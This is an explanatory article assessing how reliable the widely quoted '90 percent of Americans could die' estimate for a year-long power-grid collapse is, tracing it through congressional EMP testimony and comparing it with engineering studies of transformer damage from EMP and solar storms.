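# How reliable are death estimates for a long collapse of the power grid?

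## What a grid-collapse death estimate says

A grid-collapse death estimate is an estimate of how many people would die if a large area lost electricity and operators could not restore it within days. The best known is that a year-long nationwide blackout in the United States could kill up to 90 percent of the population through starvation, disease and social breakdown. Peter Vincent Pry presented this estimate at a House hearing on the EMP threat in May 2015 and credited it to the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up and where Pry had been staff director. (An EMP, or electromagnetic pulse, is a burst of electromagnetic energy, in this case from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground.) That summer R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a Senate committee two figures for the share of the population that would die "within a year or so", two-thirds and 90 percent, according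 to Power Magazine's *Expert: 90% of U.S. Population Could Die* (2015). Ten years later the claim still appeared in headlines, such as Townhall's *This Expert Says 90 Percent of Americans Could Die in a Year* (2025).

Weiss and Weiss (2019), in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, reviewed the hearings, commission reports and scientific papers and found no published model behind the estimate. The estimate could still be right, but without a model to check, the only way to judge it is to break the claim into parts and test each one. That requires some understanding of how a grid runs, how it fails and what depends on it.

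### How a grid runs and restarts

Power stations have to generate as much electricity as customers are using at each moment, because the grid stores almost none. High-voltage transformers raise the voltage so that power can travel long distances, and smaller transformers at thousands of substations lower it for local use. Operators run the grid from control centres, using systems called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). These systems collect measurements from sensors on the lines and in the substations, combine them into a picture of the grid, and send commands back to the equipment.

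Generators and lines also have protective devices that disconnect them when voltage or frequency strays too far from normal. This prevents damage to the equipment, but each disconnection puts more strain on the rest of the grid. On 28 April 2025, a series of such disconnections blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigation page of ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, voltage rose quickly, generators in Spain disconnected one after another, and both countries' grids were down by 12:33.

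Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators restart a collapsed grid with a few "black-start" plants that can get going without it. O'Brien, Cassiadoro and colleagues (2022), writing for the US Department of Energy, list emergency diesel generators, batteries and small hydropower units as the usual on-site power sources for these plants. The black-start plant then energises a line to the next station, and so on outward. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) puts nuclear plants early in the order, since they need outside power to shut down safely, along with the pumping stations that keep gas flowing to gas-fired generators. Local circuits follow, with hospitals near the front. Several "islands" of supply may grow at once until operators can synchronise and join them. If a neighbouring grid is still running, operators can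 more easily work inward from the edge of the dark area.

Spain and Portugal did both. By 15:30 Spain had eight black-start islands running and had begun to reconnect to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first black-start attempts failed and certain lines kept tripping, but Portugal's transmission system was back by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00, less than sixteen hours after the collapse. This is only partly reassuring, because Spain and Portugal had working grids next door, and a collapse across the whole United States would leave far fewer live connections to rebuild from. Operators also can't rehearse the full procedure without switching off the grid. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator complained in October 2026 that the country's restoration process had never had a complete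 test.

A blackout of this kind can cover a huge area and still end quickly if the equipment survives. A year-long blackout requires broken equipment, and the usual candidate is the high-voltage transformer. Manufacturers build most of these units to order, often for one site. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) put the lead time for some critical grid components at up to a year in routine circumstances. Weiss and Weiss gave 12 to 24 months for a transformer built in the United States. Waits have since grown. A survey in the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid, according to Power Magazine. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) was reporting waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University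 expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

Those waits are for normal commercial orders, so they are not estimates of how long a blackout would last, though some of the gloomier scenarios come close to treating them that way. In an emergency, utilities could draw on spares, ration power and route around a failed substation. They could also use transformers designed for emergencies. In a 2013 demonstration, a US government programme moved three compact units from St. Louis to Houston and installed them in under a week. This showed that the idea works, but it is weak evidence about replacing hundreds of transformers.

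### Four ways to lose the grid

The literature usually covers four causes: EMP, geomagnetic storms, cyberattack and physical attack. They break different things, which affects how long the power stays off.

An EMP does its harm in stages. The fastest part lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can burn out microelectronics, including the control systems described above. The slowest part drives currents along transmission lines and into the transformers at either end. A geomagnetic storm has a similar effect to this slowest part, but without the damage to electronics. The Sun throws out plasma and magnetic field, which disturb the Earth's field. *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms* (Sidder, 2026) describes how this sets up currents that destabilise transmission as they pass through the largest transformers. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid in 93 seconds and left six million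 people without power for about nine hours. The grid collapsed so quickly that its transformers probably didn't have time to overheat.

Cyberattacks target the grid's control systems. Hackers attacked the Ukrainian grid in December 2015, but Weiss and Weiss judge that they did little damage because the grid was not fully automated. Physical attacks target the hardware, as when people fired on a substation at Metcalf, near San Jose, California, in April 2013.

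If an attacker only switches equipment off, the transformers stay intact and operators face a restart more like Spain's, though a slower one if they have lost their instruments and must send crews to find the damage. An attack or storm that wrecks hundreds of transformers creates a different problem, and engineers disagree about whether any of the four causes could do that across a country.

### The cascade

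Deaths in a long blackout would come mostly from an infrastructure cascade, in which the failure of one system brings down others.

Running water fails early in a long blackout. The pumps that fill water towers and the plants that treat the water need electricity, so taps work only while the stored water and backup generators last. People die after three or four days without water, and they will drink unsafe water well before that. Sewage treatment stops too, which is why Weiss and Weiss expect outbreaks of diseases such as cholera. Boiling the water would help households that have a way to heat it.

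Fuel is the next link, and probably the most important one. Petrol stations use electric pumps to lift fuel from underground tanks, and the pipelines and refineries that supply them also need electricity. Trucks keep moving until their tanks are empty, and then deliveries stop, including deliveries of diesel for backup generators.

Food depends on those trucks. Regional warehouses typically hold about 30 days' supply of perishable food, but most of it would spoil without refrigeration. Farms need diesel for tractors, power for irrigation and feed, and fertiliser from factories that run on electricity. A week-long blackout hardly disrupts farming and fertiliser production, but one that lasts through a harvest could.

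All of these failures affect hospitals at once. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries. They also need clean water, drugs, and staff who can get to work. Patients who depend on machines at home have even less protection and may be among the first to die.

The effects of an outage also make the grid harder to restore. Without power, gas pumping stations stop, so gas-fired power stations have nothing to burn, and repair crews need fuel too. Pry wrote in his testimony that after seven days the emergency generators at nuclear reactors would run out of fuel, and the reactors and their spent-fuel ponds would melt down and burn. Restoration plans give nuclear plants early priority, partly to prevent such accidents.

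DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, suggests that essential goods and services would be at risk by about the third day, or later where people have prepared. That seems a fair guess for when serious trouble would start, but it is a much weaker guide to how the collapse would end, because accounts of the cascade usually assume that nobody responds. In practice officials would ration diesel, send generators to pumping stations and truck in water, and people would leave. At each step of the cascade there would be some supplies to draw on and some possible response. The toll depends on whether those run out before the power returns, and on whether help can come from outside the blackout area.

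### Four numbers in one

An estimate of deaths from grid collapse therefore has four parts: the chance of the event, the area affected (counted in people), the duration, and the death fraction, meaning deaths divided by the population that lost power. They fit together like this:

deaths if it happens = people without power × death fraction for that duration

expected deaths = chance of the event × deaths if it happens

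The top line is a conditional death estimate, which is the number of people a specified blackout would kill, regardless of how likely that blackout is. Pry's claim is of this kind. He estimated that a year-long blackout of the whole country, which he counted as 310 million people, would kill up to 90 percent of them. Later versions leave out some of these details. In early 2025, the historian William Forstchen told Fox News that 80 to 90 percent of Americans would be dead a year after an EMP strike. His version assumes that the strike would cause a year-long national blackout, and it drops the "up to".

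People who model catastrophic risk from AI come across the figure when they estimate an AI system's uplift, the chance or scale of harm it adds to what an attacker could do without it. An attack on the grid is a natural scenario to include, and they need an estimate of how many people would die if the grid collapsed. They can take one from the EMP debate, but it may be the wrong one, because it is for a country whose grid stays down for a year, while a cyberattack might leave every transformer intact.

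A small sum with real inputs shows how an error in one part carries through. Weiss and Weiss cite an estimate that a solar storm as strong as the largest on record, in 1859, has a 12 percent chance of hitting the Earth in any decade. Someone in a hurry might combine that with Pry's figures:

0.12 × 310 million × 0.9 ≈ 33 million expected deaths per decade

But a 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's, which Weiss and Weiss also cite, put the number of Americans at risk from such a storm at 20 to 40 million. Using 30 million instead of 310 million lowers the estimate to about 3.2 million deaths. If the death fraction is also 9 percent instead of 90, the estimate drops to about 320,000, roughly a hundredth of the starting figure. None of these three totals is usable, because the 12 percent is the chance of the storm, and only some such storms would cause a long blackout. The longest outages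 in the Lloyd's report also lasted one to two years, so many of those 30 million people would have had power again much sooner.

The parts also depend on each other, which is easy to miss when they are simply multiplied. Neighbouring regions with power can send water tankers and food convoys to 30 million people without it, but most of that help is gone if 310 million lose power together. A death fraction guessed for the whole country therefore does not apply to a single region. Duration is even harder to account for, because it affects the death fraction, and not necessarily in proportion. If stocks and generators carry most people through two weeks, it barely matters whether the outage lasts three days or ten, but whether it lasts ten days or sixty may matter more than anything else in the estimate.

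The phrase "up to" marks an upper bound, so "up to 90 percent" is true whether 90 percent of people die or 2 percent do. A central estimate is the value that the true figure is as likely to be above as below. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. These three figures can differ widely. Suppose an analyst thinks that a year-long national blackout has a 70 percent chance of killing 1 percent of the population, a 25 percent chance of killing 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance of killing 90 percent. (The numbers are invented.) The upper bound is 90 percent, the central estimate is 1 percent, and the expected value is 7.7 percent (0.7 + 2.5 + 4.5).

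Entering 90 percent in a risk model would overstate the expected toll of 7.7 percent almost twelvefold. Entering 1 percent would understate it almost eightfold, because more than half of the expected toll comes from the small chance of the worst case. So an analyst who finds no model behind the 90 percent figure still has to decide how much weight to give it. Moving five more percentage points of probability from the mildest case to the worst raises the expected toll from 7.7 to about 12 percent.

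## Tracing the 90 percent figure to its source

How much weight the 90 percent figure deserves depends partly on how people arrived at it. Pry credited it to the EMP Commission, which could mean either the Commission's printed reports or its members' answers to questions in Congress. The reports gave the members' agreed view, while an answer given on the spot is one person's opinion, however expert. Ten years later, the two are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to read the statements from oldest to newest and note who was speaking, whether the Commission had agreed on the words, and how long a blackout the speaker had in mind.

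### Before the percentage

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who later sat on the Commission, was warning Congress about EMP by 1997. *Statement of Dr. Lowell Wood* (1997), given to a House committee, describes an attack with a single modest bomb that would leave the United States "thrown back decades in time" as an industrial country. Wood was mainly concerned about the country's electrical and electronic equipment, which he valued at more than ten thousand dollars per person, and he noted that the pulse itself would not hurt anyone.

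Two years later Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman from Maryland, chaired a hearing on EMP at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The transcript is the House Small Business Committee's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999). Wood told the hearing about 1970s studies of how the country would recover from a nuclear war. In those studies, he said, America "remains stuck in the very early 20th century" until electrical equipment trickles in from abroad. This was the closest any witness came to citing a model of national recovery. But Wood did not name the studies, and they dealt with an all-out nuclear war, in which blast, fire and fallout would have wrecked much more than the grid.

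Another witness, Gordon Soper, was more cautious. Soper, a retired Defense Department official who also later joined the Commission, said that the consequences of exposing a whole continent's electronics to EMP were "simply not calculable to any degree of certainty". He was talking about damage to equipment, which an analyst would have to determine before estimating deaths.

Bartlett later recalled another exchange from that hearing. Wood had compared a heavy EMP attack to a giant time machine that would take the country's technology back a century. Bartlett objected that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. As Bartlett remembered it, Wood calmly agreed and said that the population "will shrink until it can be supported by the technology".

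That reply is an early form of the carrying-capacity argument, missing only a number. The argument is an inference that without electricity a country could support only the population it had before it had electricity.

The number came on 22 July 2004, when the Commission presented its first report to the House Armed Services Committee. The 9/11 Commission published its report on the same day, and the EMP hearing got almost no press coverage. Near the end, according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S.* (2005), Bartlett retold the time-machine story and suggested that the population might shrink by "a good two-thirds". Wood replied that in the late 19th century the continent's population had been "almost a factor of 10 smaller". He did not turn this into a percentage, but the step is short:

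share lost = 1 − (population then ÷ population now) = 1 − 1/10 = 90 percent

This is the earliest version of the arithmetic found. Bartlett's two-thirds and Wood's nine-tenths come from the same argument applied to different earlier populations. Bartlett was thinking of a century before, when the country had roughly 80 million people. Wood's factor of ten implies about 30 million, which is closer to the 1860 census than to any count from late in the nineteenth century. Wood was evidently speaking from memory. He also said that 70 percent of the population had then lived on farms, whereas Weiss and Weiss, drawing on the Commission's own 2008 report, put the share at nearly 40 percent in 1900.

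Wood was describing what would happen if electricity and fuel both "stayed away for a substantial interval of time", long enough for the country to miss a harvest and starve the following winter. He did not say how long that interval would be.

Graham, the Commission's chairman, gave no death total in the open session. He said that an EMP attack could, over weeks or months, kill more people than a nuclear weapon aimed at a city, because outside help could not quickly reach so large an area. He also told the committee that the United States "does not have the ability to model such complex interactions" as those between power, telecommunications, transport and fuel. If he was right, nobody could have modelled the deaths that would follow when these systems brought each other down.

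### Wood's range, March 2005

Eight months later Wood stated the figure outright at a Senate subcommittee hearing, where he was standing in for Graham. The chairman, Jon Kyl of Arizona, was the only senator present, and he asked what an EMP attack would do.

Wood began with a warning, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005). Nobody had ever carried out a large EMP attack, so the Commission had to extrapolate twice. Engineers used measurements from high-altitude nuclear tests, mostly in the early 1960s, to reproduce the conditions in something like a laboratory and expose military and civilian equipment to them. The Commission then had to judge, from the damage to individual pieces of equipment, what the same pulse would do to a whole country. Wood called these "very important qualifications" and said they left technical experts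 room to disagree.

He then gave a range, from something like an ordinary large blackout, with perhaps $20 billion in losses and "essentially no loss of life", to an event that could set the country back a century or more and "might cause the deaths of 90 percent of its people". The outcome would depend on the type of weapon, where and how high it exploded, and how well the country had prepared. Kyl observed that the worst case would require many things to coincide.

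Both of Wood's extrapolations were about equipment. Estimating deaths requires a third, from a country without power to the number of its people who die, and Wood did not describe how the Commission had made it. This third extrapolation is the least secure, because the first two at least began with nuclear tests and damage seen in the laboratory, while no test has shown what happens to a large industrial country that goes a year without electricity.

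A few minutes later Wood gave a different figure, and this time he attributed it to the Commission. It estimated that if the lights stayed off for more than a year, deaths would reach "the tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Wood said that the country would miss the harvest and have nothing except what it had in the 1880s. "Most Americans will die in that interval," he added.

Wood thus described three different death tolls in one hearing. The United States then had about 296 million people. Tens of millions of deaths means roughly 7 percent of the population (20 million) to 30 percent (90 million), "most Americans" means at least 148 million, and 90 percent means about 266 million. The phrase "perhaps a great deal more" is consistent with all three, but Wood attributed only the estimate of tens of millions to the Commission. He offered 90 percent as the upper end of what might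 happen.

Other parts of his testimony suggest that the larger numbers should not be taken too literally. He told Kyl that a very large attack would kill four million babies within two weeks because they would have no formula. About four million American children were under one at the time, so he was predicting the death of nearly every baby in the country, including those who were breastfed. He made an exception for a regional attack, where the rest of the country could help. He was trying to get a distracted Congress to act, and although he was open about the uncertainty at the start, he was speaking much more freely by the end.

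Pry, who was at the same table, said he completely agreed with Wood about the range of uncertainty, and he used a more modest figure. He said a terrorist who set off a crude nuclear weapon in New York might kill a couple of hundred thousand people, while an EMP attack offered "a possibility of actually killing millions". Ten years later, he gave Congress a figure of "up to 90 percent".

### What the Commission printed

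The model behind the 90 percent figure is unlikely to be classified, judging by Wood's account of the Commission's report. He told Kyl that the main body was unclassified or about to become so, that a second part, on the armed forces, was secret, and that a third, on who might attack, when, and why, was top secret. An estimate of civilian deaths from a long blackout would naturally go in neither classified part but in the volume on civilian infrastructure, which in 2005 was still going through security review.

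Graham presented that volume to the House in July 2008. In its preface, which Weiss and Weiss quote, the Commission warned that if the country lost much of its electrical infrastructure for any substantial time, the consequences would probably be catastrophic and "many people will die". It reasoned that people in dense cities and suburbs would lack the basic means of staying alive. The food chapter, where a reader would most expect a death total, does not contain one. Weiss and Weiss cite eight passages of the volume, from the preface to page 143, but could not validate a source for the 90 percent figure.

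The Commission may have left working papers. Graham said in 2004 that its staff had produced extensive papers and analyses, and Pry mentioned studies of blackouts after hurricanes and ice storms. Someone may yet find a calculation of the 90 percent figure among them. If one exists, Wood must have summarised it in 2005 as tens of millions of deaths, perhaps a great deal more, and the Commission must then have chosen to leave it out of its chapter on food.

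The Commission reported again in 2017, and Weiss and Weiss cite one of those volumes. The volume recommends an electric field strength for engineers to plan against, which is relevant to the dispute over how many transformers would fail but does not help find a model of deaths.

### The novel and the chairman, July 2008

The figure next appears in William Forstchen's 2009 novel *One Second After*, which follows a small town in the hills of North Carolina through the year after an EMP attack. Wood had already used the figure in his 2005 Senate testimony, so the claim did not begin as fiction, although people often assume it did because the novel is famous.

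But the novel did play a part. Bartlett had read a copy before publication, and he described the plot at the hearing where Graham presented the infrastructure volume. A ship off the American coast launches a missile, and the attackers then sink the ship to hide where the missile came from. The weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down infrastructure across the country. A year later, in Bartlett's summary, 90 percent of the population is dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. The hill communities of North Carolina lose 80 percent. Bartlett said he understood this to be a realistic assessment of what a really robust attack could do.

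"We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied, according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He said that the Commission had no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure when most of them did not provide their own food, but that it was possible to look back to an era when people did. He said that ten percent of the population, or 30 million people, was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

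Graham started with the survival rate in Bartlett's question, converted it into 30 million people, and judged that a rural economy could support about that many. This checks whether the number is plausible, but only roughly, because someone who started with 20 or 60 million survivors might have found those numbers plausible too. The section on starvation covers whether pre-electric population is the right yardstick at all.

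Graham said "we" while testifying on behalf of the Commission, and none of the five colleagues sitting behind him objected. One of them was Soper, who in 1999 had called the consequences for the country's electronics incalculable. This is the best evidence that the Commission stood behind the 90 percent figure, and it is fair to cite the figure as the chairman's considered view. But the testimony is weaker evidence than a printed finding, because the Commission had just finished a long report on this subject and could have printed the number there.

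The setting weakens the testimony further. Bartlett had campaigned on EMP for years, and he asked Graham a leading question. He remarked that most of the committee's seats were empty. Every witness was from the Commission, because the Defense Department had declined the committee's invitation to testify, saying that it wanted to finish its own assessment first. After Graham answered, Bartlett moved on to Russian weapon designs. In this hearing and in those of 2004 and 2005, a Commission member described the death of most of the population, and nobody asked how the Commission had reached that conclusion.

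### How the figure hardened

Pry's 2015 testimony included neither the low end of Wood's range nor the warning about extrapolation. It gave only the upper bound, now with a definite duration of one year, and attributed it to the Commission. Pry could cite Graham's "we think" for that attribution, but the printed reports contain no such figure, only the phrase "many people".

In his testimony that summer, Woolsey cited two estimates, two-thirds and 90 percent, the same numbers that Bartlett and Wood had exchanged in 2004. The match may be chance, but the most likely explanation so far is that his estimates came from that exchange. If so, they were two men's guesses at how far back in time to look, not separate studies that roughly agreed, and the testimony adds no independent support for the 90 percent figure.

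The 80 to 90 percent that Forstchen gave Fox News looks like a similar case. In his novel, according to Bartlett's summary, 80 percent of people die in the hills and 90 percent die nationally. By the time he gave Fox News his figure, a number in that range had appeared in testimony and then in the novel, the novel had come up in a question in Congress, and the chairman's answer had been cited in later testimony. Forstchen may have worked out his figures himself or taken them from the Commission's members. Either way, the novel and the testimony are not two independent sources.

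A figure can change even when the same person repeats it. In the spring of 1999 Bartlett attended a meeting in Vienna where Vladimir Lukin, a senior Russian legislator, talked about what Russia could do to the United States with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. About five weeks later Bartlett told his own hearing that Lukin had said it would shut the country down "for a month or two". In 2004, and again in 2008, he said Lukin's estimate was "six months or so". When Pry quoted the same threat to the Senate in 2005, he gave no duration. Bartlett had heard Lukin through an interpreter, and he surely meant to report him accurately each time. But the American death toll after one month without power would be very different from the toll after six, and a researcher who found only the later versions would have no reason to suspect an earlier one.

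### The 2019 review

The review by Weiss and Weiss is the best-known attempt to find the source of the figure. They took the 90 percent from Pry's 2015 testimony, but they found no published model for it and could not validate a primary source. They added that Graham's 2004 testimony expressed similar concerns without estimating deaths.

The finding about the model holds, and Graham's 2004 remark that the country could not model such interactions strengthens it. The finding about the primary source needs correcting. Weiss and Weiss cite neither the 2005 Senate hearing nor the 2008 House hearing, where Wood gave the figure and Graham endorsed it. They cite the 2004 hearing and quote Wood saying that the country would miss the harvest and starve. Their quotation begins two sentences after his statement that the earlier population was almost ten times smaller. They had access to this arithmetic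 but left it out, perhaps because it is too brief to look like the basis for anything.

The 90 percent figure comes from the testimony of qualified people who had studied EMP for two years or more. As far as anyone has shown, its basis is a simple comparison with the size of the population in the 19th century. These people knew a great deal about how a pulse damages electronics, but that gives them no special authority on how many people would starve, which depends on food stocks, farming, migration, rationing and foreign aid.

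### The argument over motives

Critics have objected to the EMP campaign from the start, though mostly on other grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2004), published a month after the Commission's first hearing, noted that some experts doubted that an attack was likely soon and that the damage would be as great as the Commission feared. In 1997 the chairman of a presidential commission on infrastructure had told Congress that the threat was remote and did not warrant serious consideration.

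Patrick Disney made the political version of the objection in a 2011 *Atlantic* article, *The Campaign to Terrify You about EMP*. He argued that a group of conservatives, including the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and the members of a congressional "EMP Caucus", were exaggerating the danger. He wrote that they usually proposed missile defence, often together with pre-emptive war. Weiss and Weiss quote the article and respond that Disney had worked for the National Iranian American Council, which others had accused of lobbying for Iran, but this does not address his argument. They also think the critics largely won, because much of the public came to see EMP as a cause of the far right.

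Members of the Commission and their allies in Congress had already answered the charge of partisanship. Curt Weldon, the Republican who had pushed for the Commission with Bartlett, told the 2004 hearing there was "not a partisan bone in their body". Graham said that the defence secretary had nominated seven of the nine members and the head of the federal emergency agency the other two, and that the leaders of both parties had approved them. All of them served without pay. Ike Skelton, a Democrat, chaired the House committee that heard Graham in 2008, and several other Democrats on it took the threat as seriously as the Republicans did.

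Their recommendations also count against the claim that their real aim was to sell missile interceptors, because they spent so long on other measures, such as fuses and locomotives. In 2005 Pry proposed buying about 150 spare transformers and keeping them in metal sheds. He also wanted plans to power food warehouses and hospitals with diesel-electric locomotives, which can each generate about a megawatt. When a congressman asked about missile defence in 2008, Graham recommended using it, but he said that there was "no magic bullet" and listed it as one step among many.

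When people objected that an attack was improbable, Bartlett replied, as he did at every hearing, that his house was unlikely to burn down but he still insured it. Graham compared the doubters with officials who had not believed that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings. When asked in 2008 why the country's leaders took so little interest, he suggested asking a sociologist.

Neither side was really discussing the death fraction. Disney complained about who was raising the alarm and what they wanted. The insurance argument is about whether to prepare for an unlikely disaster, and it applies equally whether a year-long blackout would kill 90 percent of the population or 5 percent. Motive still matters a little, because in 2005 and again in 2008 the Commission's representatives were asking Congress to extend the Commission's life, which gave them an incentive to put the worst case first.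 That is a reason to look for the rest of the range, which Wood, to his credit, had supplied.

### A checklist for tracing a figure

The same procedure works on any alarming number that arrives with an official-sounding source:

1. Copy the figure with everything attached to it: the duration, the area, and any "up to", "could" or "most". If the version you have lacks these, look for an older one that has them.
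2. Follow the citations back to the earliest dated record. Where someone is retelling a remark, prefer the version closest in time to the event.
3. Read at least a page on either side of the number. The arithmetic, the warning about uncertainty or a second and smaller estimate may be there.
4. Record whether the words come from an agreed report, a prepared statement or an answer to a question. For an answer, copy the question too.
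5. Work out whether the reasoning leads to the number or starts from it.
6. Before counting two sources as two, check whether both got the number from the same place.
7. Look for what an expert's expertise covers. An engineer's view of transformer damage and the same engineer's view of famine deserve different weights.
8. Write the result on one line, with its gaps, and keep that line next to the number wherever it goes. For the 90 percent figure it might read: "Upper bound for a national blackout of a year or more; Commission members in testimony, 2005 and 2008; inferred from 19th-century population; no published model found."

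## Checking how much of the grid would fail, and for how long

The 90 percent figure depends on the whole country losing power for a year or more, which Wood, Graham and Pry assumed when they talked about deaths. This assumption is easier to check than the death fraction, because engineers have published calculations of what an EMP or a solar storm would do to transformers, and attackers have already hit real grids.

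Most of the engineers agree that a severe event could black out several states at once. They disagree about how much equipment would break, which mainly determines how long the blackout would last. Kappenman produced some of the gloomiest estimates while working for the consulting firm Metatech, but even he wrote in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010) that he could predict a collapse with more certainty than permanent damage.

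### What the pulse damages

An EMP arrives in three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. E1, the fastest, begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of atoms in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which makes them give off an intense radio-like wave. The wave peaks and fades within a few tens of nanoseconds, and the usual benchmark for its peak is 50,000 volts per metre. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, explains that cables pick up the wave as antennas would and carry the surge into substation control houses. There it can destroy or disrupt the relays that tell circuit breakers when to disconnect a line. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that utilities fund, and Horton managed its EMP research.) E2 is much weaker, and Horton's team found that it posed no threat to high-voltage equipment or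 relays.

E3, the slow part, lasts for minutes. The explosion heats a patch of the upper atmosphere. The hot, electrically charged air rises through the Earth's magnetic field, and its motion drives currents overhead that set up an electric field in the ground. This field is only tens of volts per kilometre, roughly a million times weaker than E1, but a transmission line adds it up along its whole length:

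voltage driving the current = field × length of line

50 volts per kilometre × 200 kilometres = 10,000 volts

(The sum assumes an even field that points along the line, so it exaggerates the voltage on most real lines.)

Transmission lines have very little resistance, so a voltage like this can push hundreds of amps through the transformers at either end. Transformers are built for alternating current, but this current flows in nearly one direction, so for part of each cycle the iron core can hold no more magnetism. The excess spreads into the surrounding metal and heats it, which can ruin the transformer. The transformer also draws a lot of reactive power, which grids need to hold up their voltage. If many transformers draw this much at once, the voltage collapses and the grid shuts down.

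The current stops when the lines disconnect, so a quick collapse like Quebec's in 1989 protects most of the transformers. The storm that year still damaged two major transformers in Quebec, according to GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms*.

### How strong the slow pulse would be

The EMP Commission's estimate starts from two Soviet nuclear tests high above Kazakhstan in 1962. Instruments at three ground sites recorded how the magnetic field changed, and Soviet scientists gave the Commission those records in the early 2000s. The Commission's *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017) explains how it used them to derive a planning figure for the United States.

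The Commission converted the magnetic records into electric fields. The conversion depends on how well the ground conducts electricity down to hundreds of kilometres, and the Commission chose types of ground that produce strong fields. Because the Soviet instruments were not where the field was strongest, it then scaled the result up to 66 volts per kilometre. Adjusting for latitude raised this to 85 for the southern part of the continental United States and lowered it to 38 for Alaska. The Commission said that 85 was not an absolute worst case, that EPRI's estimates were too low by at least a factor of three, and that new studies by EPRI were unnecessary.

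Other bodies used lower numbers. Los Alamos National Laboratory gave EPRI a field that peaked at 35 volts per kilometre. As energy secretary, Brouillette (2021) recommended in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* that utilities test their equipment against 50. He described this as twice the threat level his department then assessed, which implies an assessed level of 25. In *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019), CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, advises operators with the strictest needs to plan for 85, so two federal agencies have given utilities different numbers.

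The two numbers differ partly because they describe different conditions. The 85 is a peak for the most exposed part of the country. The 50 applies further north, at a latitude of 40 degrees, and includes a margin for weapons that may exist over the next 30 to 50 years. A peak also covers only a small area, which turned out to matter more than either side had stressed.

### How many transformers it would ruin

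*From Doomsday to Reality* (EPRI Journal, 2017) summarises EPRI's first estimate of transformer damage from E3, published that February. EPRI estimated that 3 to 14 large transformers would be at risk of overheating, depending on where the weapon exploded. Its engineers argued that earlier researchers had erred by considering either the size of the current or its duration, but not the two together. Horton compared this to passing a hand through a candle flame, which does no harm unless the hand stays there.

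EPRI repeated the work in 2019 with the Los Alamos field, and again in EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022). The method was the same each time. The engineers picked 11 hypothetical targets across the country and calculated the current in tens of thousands of transformers for each one. They then worked out how hot the vulnerable parts would get and counted the transformers that passed a temperature limit, with stricter limits for units in poor condition. The results of the later studies were:

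| Field | Thermal models | Transformers at risk, depending on target |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | 5 | 3 to 21 |
| Los Alamos, 35 V/km | 89 | 13 to 49 |
| Energy Department strength, Commission's pattern on the ground, 25 V/km | 89 | 0 or 1 |
| Energy Department strength, Commission's pattern on the ground, 50 V/km | 89 | 2 to 8 |

The field pattern that EPRI took from the Commission had the higher peak but did less damage than the Los Alamos field. Its strongest part covers only about 1,000 square kilometres and fades quickly with distance, while the Los Alamos field is spread over a much larger area. So the long argument about peak volts per kilometre was partly about the wrong quantity.

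EPRI did not run the Commission's pattern at the Commission's strength of 85. Doubling the field from 25 to 50 raised the worst result from 1 transformer to 8. If the number kept growing with the cube of the field strength, a field of 85 would give about 39 (8 × 1.7³). Two points are a poor basis for a curve, but this estimate suggests dozens of transformers rather than hundreds.

Two of EPRI's choices tended to raise its numbers. It did not know where each transformer design was installed, so it gave every transformer the hottest result from all 89 models. It also assumed that the grid would stay up throughout the event, which keeps the current flowing for longer. Almost all of the rise from 21 to 49 came from a single design, which EPRI treats as an outlier. But the American fleet contains far more than 89 designs, and some of those it didn't model may be just as vulnerable.

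### The objections, and who paid

The fullest criticism of EPRI's 2019 report came from the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists. The group objected in OTH Journal that the Los Alamos field was only 41 percent as strong as the Commission's and that EPRI had ignored the Soviet measurements. EPRI also assumed that an attacker would use a single weapon. It studied transformers and relays on the transmission system but left out power stations, local distribution and much of the communications equipment.

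The Task Force argued that E1 could disable the relays that would otherwise disconnect transformers before E3 heated them. This is a good reason to study E1 and E3 together, but it would barely change EPRI's 2022 count of overheated transformers, which already assumes that nothing disconnects. It matters more for other damage, such as faults that a working relay would have cleared.

EPRI has since addressed the point about Soviet data by using the Commission's pattern, part of which came from William Radasky, a Metatech engineer who had worked for the Commission. That pattern put fewer transformers at risk than the Los Alamos field did. The point about multiple weapons still holds, because EPRI has published nothing in these studies on more than one explosion. Several explosions would affect more of the country and leave fewer undamaged regions to help.

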